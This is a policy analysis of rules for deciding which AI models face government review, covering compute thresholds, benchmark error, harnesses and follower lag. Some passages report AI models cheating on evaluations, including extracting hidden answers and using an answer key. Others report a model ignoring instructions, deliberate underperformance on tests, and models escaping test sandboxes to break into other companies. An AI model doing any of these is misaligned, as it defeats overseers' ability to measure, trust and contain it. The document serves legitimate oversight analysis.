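The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk," and uses training compute as the first but not the only criterion for identifying them. It presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold of 10²⁶. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model meets this condition or the developer learns that it will.

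A developer can contest the classification when it notifies the Commission. It has to give well-supported reasons why its model is an exception and does not present systemic risks despite the compute used. If the Commission is not persuaded, the model stays in the category.

The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Annex XIII of the act lists what it should consider:

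- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the compute used, or related measures such as cost and energy
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- benchmarks and other evaluations of its abilities, including its autonomy and the tools it can use
- its reach among businesses, which the act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
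- the number of registered end users

A developer whose model the Commission has designated in this way can ask for a reassessment after six months, if it has new, detailed and objective reasons. It can ask again six months after an unsuccessful request.

The act defines high-impact capabilities partly in relative terms, as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, notes that this refers to the leading models instead of a fixed figure. A developer behind the leaders could therefore argue that its model used a great deal of compute but was far from the best. It would have to make this argument to the Commission, instead of being exempted automatically for a low score as under the reported American framework.

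The act does not require the Commission to test or approve a model before release. Developers test their own models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Commission can evaluate a model itself when it needs more information or has reason to suspect a systemic risk, but it does not routinely check every new model. The EU's coverage rule would still suit a review program. Compute would provide a quick default for whether a model is covered, and a panel of scientists could bring in a model that the default missed.

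### How good a measure is training compute?

Compute has a practical advantage over a benchmark because a developer can estimate it before training begins. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that regulators could also see which companies were scaling up, since large training runs need scarce chips and energy. Past results also let them predict roughly how capable the next model would be. If a company knows a year ahead that its model will exceed the threshold, the government has time to arrange a review.

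The usual estimate for the first and largest stage of training is

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁵ operations. The EU would presume that such a model had systemic risk, but the model would be well below the American state threshold. For models that use only some of their parameters at a time, the estimate counts only the active parameters.

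The compute total depends on what the law counts. Suppose that later training accounts for a fifth of all training compute, the top of the range that Ball and Ramakrishnan reported in 2025. Suppose also that the developer uses another model to write some of the training text and repeats a tenth of the first stage after crashes.

| What the law counts | Total operations |
|---|---|
| First stage of training | 6.0 × 10²⁵ |
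| Adding later training | 7.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Adding the work of writing training text, here 2 × 10²⁵ | 9.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Adding the repeated work | 10.1 × 10²⁵ |

The last line is just over 10²⁶, so the same model could be exempt or covered depending on how the law treats a few crashes. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that developers could game a threshold if they did not have to count repeated work and abandoned versions. It also recommends counting the models used to teach a smaller one. The FRONTIER Act's definition counts the original training run and later modifications but does not mention machine-written training text or repeated work. These disputes matter only for models near the threshold.

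The more serious problem is that compute has become a worse guide to ability. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, found that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released about six months earlier. A compute threshold set between the two would have covered GPT-4.5 and exempted its more capable successor. The same problem had appeared earlier, when OpenAI's small reasoning model o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding within months.

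Compute thresholds also normally cover training and leave out the compute a model uses to answer questions, even though the same model often does better when it has more time to work on a problem. Counting that compute would eventually put nearly every popular model over the threshold, including harmless ones.

Compute can still be useful as a first filter, the role Koessler and colleagues gave it. A low threshold such as 10²⁵ would miss fewer capable models than 10²⁶, and short tests could then separate the dangerous ones from the rest. But the absence of a large training run would not prove that a model was safe.

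### A small company with a strong model

A size rule fails most clearly when a company builds a highly capable model on a small budget. Suppose Company F spends $60 million a year on AI, earns $20 million, and releases a closed model that scores 80 on the government's hacking test. In the first round of the earlier example, the industry-relative cutoff is 77 and the fixed line is 60, so either capability rule would cover Company F. Neither Americans for Responsible Innovation's thresholds nor Anthropic's would cover it. The FRONTIER Act would not treat Company F as a large developer even if the company's training run exceeded 10²⁶ operations.

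Such a company was unlikely to match the leaders while the best models cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. It could more easily match what the leaders sold a year earlier, by training on another model's answers or starting from open weights. Exempting it, like exempting a large follower, therefore relies on the argument that an older ability adds little danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue for sparing small companies because a review or audit would take up a larger share of their money and staff. That burden is a reason to make their reviews cheaper, but it doesn't make their models less useful to an attacker.

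The gap will probably widen. Anthropic expects that dangerous models may need less compute over time, and suggests that a capability threshold may eventually make sense for this reason. The FRONTIER Act tells officials to consider improvements in efficiency when they review the compute and money thresholds, but allows them only to raise those thresholds. If a dangerous model became cheap to build, Congress would have to lower them.

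The EU's power to designate a model below its compute threshold is a better safeguard. Under an American version, the government could review every large company's best model and add a smaller company when officials had evidence that its model was dangerous. The Center for Data Innovation would go further and have CAISI develop a definition, updated over time, based on capabilities relevant to the risks. Either approach would make test scores part of the decision again, at least for companies below the financial thresholds.

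## Can a benchmark score decide which models are reviewed?

A test score can put a model on the wrong side of a coverage line even when everyone involved is honest. The model might have been lucky with the tasks, or the testers might have given it poor tools. Developers also have a reason to want a low score if it spares them a review. Most of these problems can be remedied, but the remedies take money or testers' time, and some work better for a fixed line than for an industry-relative one.

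### Luck in the choice of tasks

A benchmark contains only a few of the tasks that testers could have written. A model able to solve 80 percent of all hacking tasks of a certain kind might solve 75 or 86 of the particular 100 it gets. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the formulas for this uncertainty. If a model either passes or fails each task, and the tasks are independent, the standard error of a score p on n tasks is

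√(p(1 − p) / n).

The 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. For a score of 80 percent on 100 tasks, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 points, so the interval extends about 8 points either way, from 72 to 88. That is wider than the 5-point margin in the example of Companies A to E. Narrowing the interval to 2 points either way would take about 1,540 tasks.

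Suppose the companies' first-round scores of 82, 79 and 74 were their models' true abilities. Company B, 3 points behind Company A, should be covered, and Company C, 8 points behind, should not. If each company's model were tested on a different set of 100 tasks, the measured gap between two companies would have a standard error of nearly 6 points. Company B would score outside the margin about one time in three, and Company C would score inside it about as often.

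Giving every company the same tasks helps. If the tasks happen to be unusually hard, they are hard for everyone, and much of the bad luck cancels out when the government subtracts one score from another. The standard error of the difference becomes

√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B),

where r is the correlation between the two models' results on individual tasks. With r at 0.5, the error for Companies A and B falls from 5.6 points to 4.0, and the chance of wrongly exempting Company B falls from about one in three to about one in four. That is still a lot of mistakes for a rule with legal or commercial consequences. Miller suggests that new tests contain at least 1,000 questions, which under his assumptions is enough to detect a 3-point gap four times out of five.

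Many difficult benchmarks are much smaller. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro once set a record of 13 percent on 48 of the benchmark's research-level mathematics problems, beating Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think by one problem. Epoch noted that the difference was not statistically significant. Under an industry-relative rule with no margin, the government would have reviewed one company and exempted the other because of that problem. Much larger gaps can also be due to chance. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 percent of one group of 28 problems and 55 percent of the other 20, and this difference was not significant either.

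The formula understates the error when tasks are related. If 20 hacking tasks all use the same practice website, a model that works well on that site might solve all of them, so they provide much less information than 20 independent tasks. Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the simple one on one reading test with many questions about each passage. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical testing software reports errors 40 to 60 percent too small. If the error is 50 percent too small, an interval stated as 4 points either way should be 8.

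Models also answer differently from one attempt to the next. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for comparing test results, warns that a model's scores on two runs of the same test can differ by more than the published gap between two competing models. Averaging repeated runs reduces this variation but can't correct for an unrepresentative choice of tasks.

The industry-relative threshold also tends to exempt slightly more models than it should, because the cutoff rises with the top score, and the highest of several uncertain scores is probably a lucky one. If three equally good models take the same 100 tasks, the top score will on average be about 2 points above the average of the three.

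OpenAI and Anthropic usually treat doubtful cases as over the line. If a government did the same, the first round would add Company E to the four companies covered by the fixed line at 60, and Company C to the two covered by the relative rule. A fixed line can also benefit from shared tasks if officials define it by a reference model, such as the first one known to have completed a whole network attack. They would rerun that model whenever they changed the test, and cover any model that did at least as well.

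### The same model with different tools

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored both 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which models play unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). The difference came mainly from the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and passes on its moves. With the Standard harness, Astra had to rely on notes it chose to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness kept Astra's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condensed long histories.

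With a 5-point margin, the higher score would produce a cutoff of 94.9. The same model, tested with the Standard harness, would miss that cutoff by 32 points.

Astra's score also depended on how much reasoning it was set to do. On the Standard harness, it scored 17.5 percent at the low setting and 62.7 percent at the maximum. With reasoning turned off, it scored 35.2 percent, twice its score at the low setting, so testers can't assume they know whether a setting will raise or lower the score. On the other harness, it scored at least 96 percent at every setting.

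OpenAI had complained about the test two months earlier, when GPT-5.6 Sol did badly. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew long, so Sol had to keep working out each game again. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the old moves, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 percent to 38.3 percent. OpenAI wanted its product to look better, but ARC Prize's own results with Astra support its complaint.

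A model's score also depends on the tools it can use. In October 2025, Epoch AI found that ChatGPT Agent, the only model in its comparison with a web search tool, had solved 14 FrontierMath problems that none of the others had. Attackers can search the web, so a government that tested a model's hacking ability without web search would probably underestimate the danger.

With a fixed line, testers should get the best result they can, because criminals will use whatever works. A relative rule also has to be fair between companies, and the two aims conflict. ARC Prize uses the common harness to compare companies, and the provider's harness to see what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. A common harness might hold back one company's model much more than another's. If each company chooses its own harness, the ranking depends partly on how much effort each puts into the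 test.

Scores from different harnesses are easy to confuse. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that press reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent on the Standard harness. The fair comparison was Astra's 62.7 percent with Sol's 7.8. Officials who made the same mistake would set the cutoff much too high and might exempt everyone except the leader.

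The government could test each model twice, once with a common harness and once with the developer's recommended settings, and count the higher score. But the government would depend on the developer to disclose the best settings. OpenAI published its two settings because a higher score was good for business, and a company that wanted to avoid a review would have less reason to publish settings that raise its score.

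### When a model cheats on the test

Testers can also disagree about how to score a model's attempts. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, it detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had evaluated using the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated Sol's time horizon in three ways.

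| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR trusts |

METR did not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement. The choice of estimate also changes Sol's ranking. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while 270 hours would put it far ahead of both. A relative rule might therefore exempt Sol under the first method, but under the third it would cover Sol and probably exempt every other model. A fixed threshold of 8 hours would cover Sol whichever estimate officials used, though the first estimate's interval extends below 8 hours.

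Counting cheating as failure makes sense for a test of programming but is harder to defend for a test of hacking, because breaking into the scoring system is itself a kind of hacking. The government could give no points for the task but treat the break-in as a separate reason to review the model. It should also decide how to handle such cases before it sees the scores.

METR still concluded, from other OpenAI test results and the long-term trend, that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research. Officials could weigh similar evidence, but the benchmark would then be only one part of the decision.

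Cheating may also be hard to notice. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6, during a web research test, guessed which test it was taking, found the answer key and used it. A tester who looked only at the final answers would have given it full marks for research.

### Tests with broken tasks

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems that AI companies long used to compare their models. Three experts had checked every problem before OpenAI published the set. But OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that an older model had often failed to solve. OpenAI found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. One test accepted a solution only if it contained a function with a particular name, which the instructions never mentioned.

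That makes 82 flawed problems, or about 16 percent of the whole benchmark. A model that solved everything else would score about 84 percent, and the best score was already 80.9 percent. OpenAI also found that three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could recall details of some problems or their solutions, which meant the models had seen them in training.

OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited that too. In eight months, models had gone from solving 23.3 percent of its 731 public tasks to solving 80.3 percent. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The mainly automated review counted 200 broken tasks, while the human engineers counted 249.

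A faulty test can overrate a model as easily as underrate it. Some of the benchmark's tests were too lax and accepted incomplete work. If every broken task had rejected correct answers, a model could hardly have scored 80 percent. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, a company that ranks AI models had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

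Keeping a benchmark's problems private doesn't prevent errors in them. Mathematicians wrote and vetted the FrontierMath problems, most of which are secret, but in June 2026 Epoch AI had to address errors in 42 percent of the full set. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that the corrections raised scores for all models and left the rankings mostly unchanged.

Impossible tasks are one fault that does more damage to a fixed line than to a rule based on distance from the top score. Suppose a tenth of the government's hacking tasks were impossible, and each company lost a tenth of its score as a result. Company A would drop from 82 to about 74 and Company B from 79 to about 71, so Company B would still be within 5 points of Company A. Company D would drop from 61 to about 55, which is below the fixed line of 60, and would avoid review under that rule.

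The obvious remedy is to have several experts check every task before a score has consequences, and to keep checking the tasks that models fail. Because the American test is classified, only people with security clearance could do this. Officials would also need a procedure for handling mistakes they find later. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in January 2026 Epoch AI found an error in its grading of one problem and regraded old answers. If a similar correction raised a model's score above the government's threshold, officials might have to decide whether to review a product that people were already using.

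### Tests that become too easy

When FrontierMath Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best score was about 5 percent, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. Fourteen months later, Astra scored 97.6 percent. Epoch AI had removed 7 problems and corrected 12 in the meantime, but those changes can explain only part of the rise. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the current set has 43 problems, two of them public. Astra therefore solved 40 of the remaining 41, and a better model could solve only one more.

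A fixed line in the middle of the test still works when scores bunch near the top. A model that solves 40 of the 41 problems is over a 60 percent line, and so is a model that could have solved much harder ones. A relative rule depends on the gaps between models' scores, which disappear near the top. With a 5-point margin, it would cover every company whose model solved at least 38 problems, including some whose models might be far behind on a harder test.

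A test that is too hard causes the same problem. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, tested five AI systems on 68 mathematical questions that were unsolved as of August 2026, and Astra scored 3 percent. A 5-point margin would put the cutoff below zero, so the rule would cover even a model that solved nothing.

Hacking tests are reaching their limits too. OpenAI tested Astra on two benchmarks that measure whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, compared with 78.5 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 42.4 percent on ExploitGym, compared with 30.3 percent for Sol. If a competitor's model scored 96 percent on the first and 33 percent on the second, a relative rule with a 5-point margin would cover it if officials had picked ExploitBench but exempt it if they had picked ExploitGym.

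OpenAI also built new tasks from recent flaws because it worried that models had seen the older tasks in training. A government using a relative rule would need to build new tasks regularly and make them hard enough to separate the leading models. With a fixed threshold, it could keep the old tasks as long as they still indicated a dangerous ability, but it would need harder ones for any second, higher threshold.

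### Scoring low on purpose

A company just above the cutoff could avoid a delay of up to 30 days by scoring a few points lower. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026) simulated markets under different kinds of regulation and found more conduct near the legal boundary when firms could calculate exactly how a rule would apply. A simulation is weak evidence about real AI companies, but the result is unsurprising.

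Which company is tempted to hide points depends on the rule. With a fixed line at 60, Company D needs to hide only 2 of its 61 points to avoid review, while Company A would have to hide 23. Under the relative rule, Company A needs to hide only 9. That would lower its score to 73, leaving Company B with the best score, 79, and the cutoff would fall to 74. Company A, which has the most dangerous model, would be exempt, and Company C, with exactly 74, would be reviewed instead.

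Companies also have reasons not to do this. They like to advertise high scores, as OpenAI did with ExploitBench, and officials would be suspicious of a model that did very well on public hacking tests and badly on theirs. These reasons are weaker for a company that offers its model's hacking ability only to selected customers, because it has less reason to publish high scores.

Deliberate underperformance is hard to detect from test results alone. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), researchers from Britain's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the research organization FAR.AI worked in two teams. One team prepared five models, two of which hid part of their ability, and the other tried to identify which ones. At first the second team classified only one of the five correctly and wrongly flagged all three honest models. It was then allowed to train the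 models further, which brought out the full ability of the two that had been hiding it. The team still classified only two of the five correctly, partly because the extra training sometimes improved honest models as well.

This is less of a problem for a coverage rule, because the government needs to know what a model can do and doesn't have to prove that anyone hid it. If extra training recovers the ability, officials can use the higher score for every model. They would need permission to train a company's model as well as test it. Taylor and colleagues also caution that their study used one underlying model and one team of testers, and that a model that underperformed on its own might resist more effectively than the ones they built to do so.

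Models can often distinguish tests from ordinary use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether records of conversations and coding sessions came from a test or from ordinary use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three closed-model companies did better than its predecessors. The study measured whether models can recognize a test when asked, not whether they behave differently when they recognize one.

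Evidence on that second question is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing a model's thoughts about being tested changed how often it acted covertly, and another that found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. Much of this research concerns whether models behave well rather than whether they hide an ability. Taylor and colleagues think basic monitoring would probably catch a current model that deliberately underperformed. At present, a misleadingly low score seems more likely to occur because a developer wants to avoid a review.

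### What a hacking score leaves out

The American threshold measures only hacking ability, and the best model in one field is not always the best in another. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, Astra led its overall index in September 2026 with 166 points, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. Astra also led in mathematics, but Fable 5.1 led in software engineering, 167 to 164. These indexes don't measure hacking or biology, but if the leader changes between fields as closely related as mathematics and programming, there is little reason to assume that the best model at hacking is also the best at biology.

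Suppose Company D's model, which scores 61 on the hacking test, scores 90 on a test of dangerous biology, and Company A's scores 84. A relative rule based on hacking would exempt the model that gives the most help with biological weapons. The fixed threshold of 60 would happen to cover it, and the government could test its biology capabilities during the review. A low hacking threshold is a crude way to catch other dangers, since models that are good at one difficult thing are often good at others, but it misses a model that is dangerous in another area and weak at hacking.

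A better rule would set a separate threshold for each danger and cover any model that crosses at least one. Averaging the scores would not work, because Company D would average 75.5 and could look unremarkable. But more thresholds mean more false alarms. A harmless model with a 5 percent chance of crossing each of three thresholds by luck has about a 14 percent chance of crossing at least one.

### When to test, and how often

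If a benchmark score decides which models are reviewed, officials have to test a model before they know whether it qualifies for review. Under the June order, the developer requests that first assessment, so a model whose developer never asks may never get a score. The government could instead run the benchmark itself on every model it can buy access to, but those models would already be on sale.

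The first test costs much less than a full review, but testing many models adds up. ARC Prize's run of Astra at the maximum setting of the Standard harness cost about $26,000. If a hacking test cost the same, scoring 50 models a year would cost $1.3 million, or 13 percent of CAISI's $10 million budget. Running each model twice with each of two harnesses, to reduce the effect of luck and find the best settings, would cost $5.2 million. Filtering models first by a measure such as training compute would reduce the number to score.

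A score also goes out of date. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public puzzle games nearly tripled without any change to the model's training. If the threshold for review had been 30 percent, the government would have exempted Sol based on its first score, but its later score, with OpenAI's two settings, would have been above the threshold. Developers also update models after release, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

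A government could let each score expire after six months and require a new test sooner if the developer substantially changed the model. The developer of a closed model knows about most such changes and can report them, but anyone might add a tool that makes an open-weight model dangerous, so the government would have to repeat the tests on those models itself.

### How much a low score proves

A high benchmark score is a better reason to review a model than a low score is to exempt it. Completing a simulated attack shows that a model can do so, unless it cheated or had already seen the answer. Failing is weaker evidence of inability, because the model might have had poor tools or a broken task, or have deliberately underperformed. Any rule that exempts models for low scores can therefore exempt a capable model, whether the threshold is fixed or relative to other models' scores.

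A scoring mistake matters more under the relative rule because an error in the leader's score moves the cutoff for every other company. Suppose better settings raised Company A's first-round score from 82 to 90, while the other companies took the test with ordinary settings. The cutoff would rise from 77 to 85, and Company B would escape review although its model had not changed. Under the fixed line, the same mistake would make no difference, since Company A was already covered and the other scores would not change.

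Mistakes that lower everyone's score by a similar proportion, such as broken tasks or a generally poor harness, harm the fixed line more than the relative rule. Officials can partly offset them by setting the line lower and accepting more reviews. Widening the margin would help the relative rule in the same way, but only up to a point. Astra's score differed by 37 points between the two harnesses, and a margin that large would have covered all five companies in the first round. The rule would then save no work compared with reviewing each company's best model, and it would still require a test.

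## What is lost and gained when a company's best model is exempt

Even with a perfectly accurate score, the government would have to decide whether a model that trails the leaders needs a review. The case for exempting it is that attackers could already get similar help elsewhere and defenders have had time to prepare. Several times in 2026, testers measured how far the followers lagged, but mostly for Chinese open-weight models. There is much less evidence about the closed models of Meta and xAI, the two companies that the American framework might exempt.

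### How far behind are the followers?

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It used its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The lag on each day from January 1 to May 28 was the time since the last date on which the leading model had not been significantly better than that day's best open-weight model.

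This method favors the open-weight model. Epoch AI redrew its benchmark results at random many times, recalculated the scores, and counted the open-weight model as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model to have the higher estimated score, the average lag rose to six months.

For hacking alone, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from those a technically trained beginner could do to those for experts with at least ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, matched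 a closed model released five months before it.

The followers did worse on The Last Ones, the simulated 32-step network attack. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, and AISI could not tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long task. DeepSeek V4-Pro fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading hacking model even when new. The four-to-seven-month range therefore describes GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro.

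The table adds estimates from CAISI (2026), CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, and Lyptus Research, whose study The Decoder covered.

| Tester | Open-weight model | Ability | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The best available since January | General | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
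| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Open models generally | Hacking | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The true lag may be somewhat longer than public benchmarks suggest. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder to improve scores on public ones. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on a private software test built by CAISI, it scored well below the older Opus 4.6. Differences like this help explain the widespread industry confusion over how to measure AI risk that Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) described.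 However, AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, came out in August 2026. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reported that Anthropic had tested the model on ExploitBench, where it produced a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview managed 56. That difference could easily be luck, and the result would put Z.ai about four months behind, counting from Mythos Preview's announcement. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has warned policymakers about open-weight models, so it had a reason to stress the result. Epoch AI's broader hacking index, built from about fifteen benchmarks, put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind.

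None of these estimates covers Meta or xAI, but Epoch AI's published scores allow a rough comparison. Meta's Muse Spark scored 155.1 on the general index when it came out on April 8, 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, released on February 5, had scored 155.3, so Meta was about two months behind. But Epoch AI's interval for Muse Spark runs from 151.5 to 163.7, so Meta could have been level with the leaders or nearly five months behind. The table's entry for xAI is Grok 4, which scored 147.4 in July 2025, about the same as OpenAI's three-month-old o3. GPT-5 scored 150 a month later. Those figures are too old to show where xAI stood when officials finished the framework.

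A two-month lag would weaken the case for the exemption. If banks and software companies needed three months to fix most of the flaws a new model could find, as in the earlier example, a margin based on their needs would have put Muse Spark under review. But the general index doesn't measure hacking ability, where Meta might be further behind.

### Can defenders use the time?

AISI concluded that defenders have "a short window to prepare" before today's strongest hacking abilities may become available without the same safeguards. Defenders may not use much of that window. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) notes that most attacks already exploit known flaws that companies have not fixed. Companies often have to test an update before installing it, in case it crashes their systems, and many updates require shutting something down for a while.

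Attackers are often faster than that. Digital Today described two cases from Google's *M-Trends 2026* in which attackers used a flaw within a day of its disclosure, once in less than ten hours. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks, said that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

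The case for a head start also depends on defenders working through a stock of old flaws before the follower's model arrives, but new software keeps adding flaws. Each published repair also gives attackers information about the flaw it fixes. Working backward from a repair to an attack used to require scarce experts. Anthropic says this bottleneck has largely gone, since Mythos Preview built working attacks from 8 of 18 recent repairs to the Firefox browser.

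A follower's model can now do this too. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had produced working attacks for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from repairs that were public but had not yet reached users. A bank could spend six months fixing everything Mythos Preview could find and still be exposed to attacks made with GLM-5.3 on the day the next repair is published.

The lead time is still valuable if defenders use it to change how they work. A company that learns to install updates within hours is safer against every later model. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has urged organizations to improve their basic security and use AI in their defenses. But it seems too strong to claim that a follower's model is harmless once defenders have had a few months to prepare. That claim holds best for old flaws in well-run organizations.

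### Weaker models with weaker safeguards

CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 has the most useful comparison of safeguards. With their filters switched off, GPT-5.5 scored 41 percent on ExploitBench and Opus 4.8 scored 38 percent, while GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent. A rule based on those scores would exempt GLM-5.2 before the other two. But anyone can download GLM-5.2, while the public can't use the American models without their filters.

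CAISI also tested the models with the safeguards that the public gets. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests but none of 10 tasks that had it develop an attack step by step without stating a malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models in the comparison, though less often than other Chinese models. The biology test measured only how often and in how much detail the models answered, so some answers may have been wrong.

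These results come from prompting the unaltered model in the ordinary way. According to Kumari, Anthropic's researchers edited GLM-5.3 so that it refused much less but still did most of its normal work. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards.

Those two weeks achieved little. The security company Irregular ran the released model through 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). In separate tests, the model repeatedly reproduced code from memory after Irregular told it not to, so people who want to use it honestly may not be able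 to rely on it to respect limits.

A low price makes a weaker model more dangerous. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, one full-length attempt at its simulated network attacks cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Opus 4.6. But more attempts do not help if the attack requires a step the model can never complete.

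The leaders still have abilities that no follower has matched. CAISI and AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in July 2026. Its safeguards did not block offensive work, but it scored only 32 percent on ExploitBench, while the leading American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to The Decoder. The most capable comparison models ran code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome, on an average of 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 never did, TechInformed reported. If the American models' safeguards failed, attackers would gain far more than they could get from Kimi K3. That supports giving the leaders the longest reviews.

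The American models in CAISI's safeguard comparison came from Anthropic and OpenAI, so the results provide no evidence about Meta's or xAI's safeguards. It would be unfair to assume that these are as weak as those of the Chinese open-weight models. A short review could supply the missing evidence.

### Break-ins during testing

In the summer of 2026, the danger that drew the most attention came from the developers' own tests. On July 21 OpenAI confirmed that its software had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. About a week later OpenAI said the models had targeted three more companies. On July 30 Anthropic disclosed three cases in which models being tested had entered other organizations' systems without permission, according to an AFP report in The Standard.

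OpenAI and Anthropic are both leaders, so these cases support watching the leaders closely. A model has to be good at hacking to break into a real company without help. But the number of known incidents at each company is an unreliable guide to risk, because it depends on what the company notices and chooses to disclose. A developer that keeps poor records would seem to have had fewer incidents than one that searched its logs carefully and published what it found.

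These accidents also depend on how well the developer isolates its tests. A follower's model that can complete a multi-stage simulated attack could probably get into a weakly defended network if a badly built test gave it a way out. The government would miss that danger if it considered only which model scored best.

A review tied to a model's release would probably have come too late to prevent the break-ins, even at the two leaders, because the developer has usually been testing a model for some time before the government gets a nearly finished version. To reduce the risk, someone would have to check the test environments much earlier.

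Covering developers suits that work better than any rule based on a model's score. A release review could still help somewhat. If testers saw that a model tended to go beyond the systems it was supposed to attack, they could warn the developer before customers connected the model to their own networks.

### What the exemption does to competition

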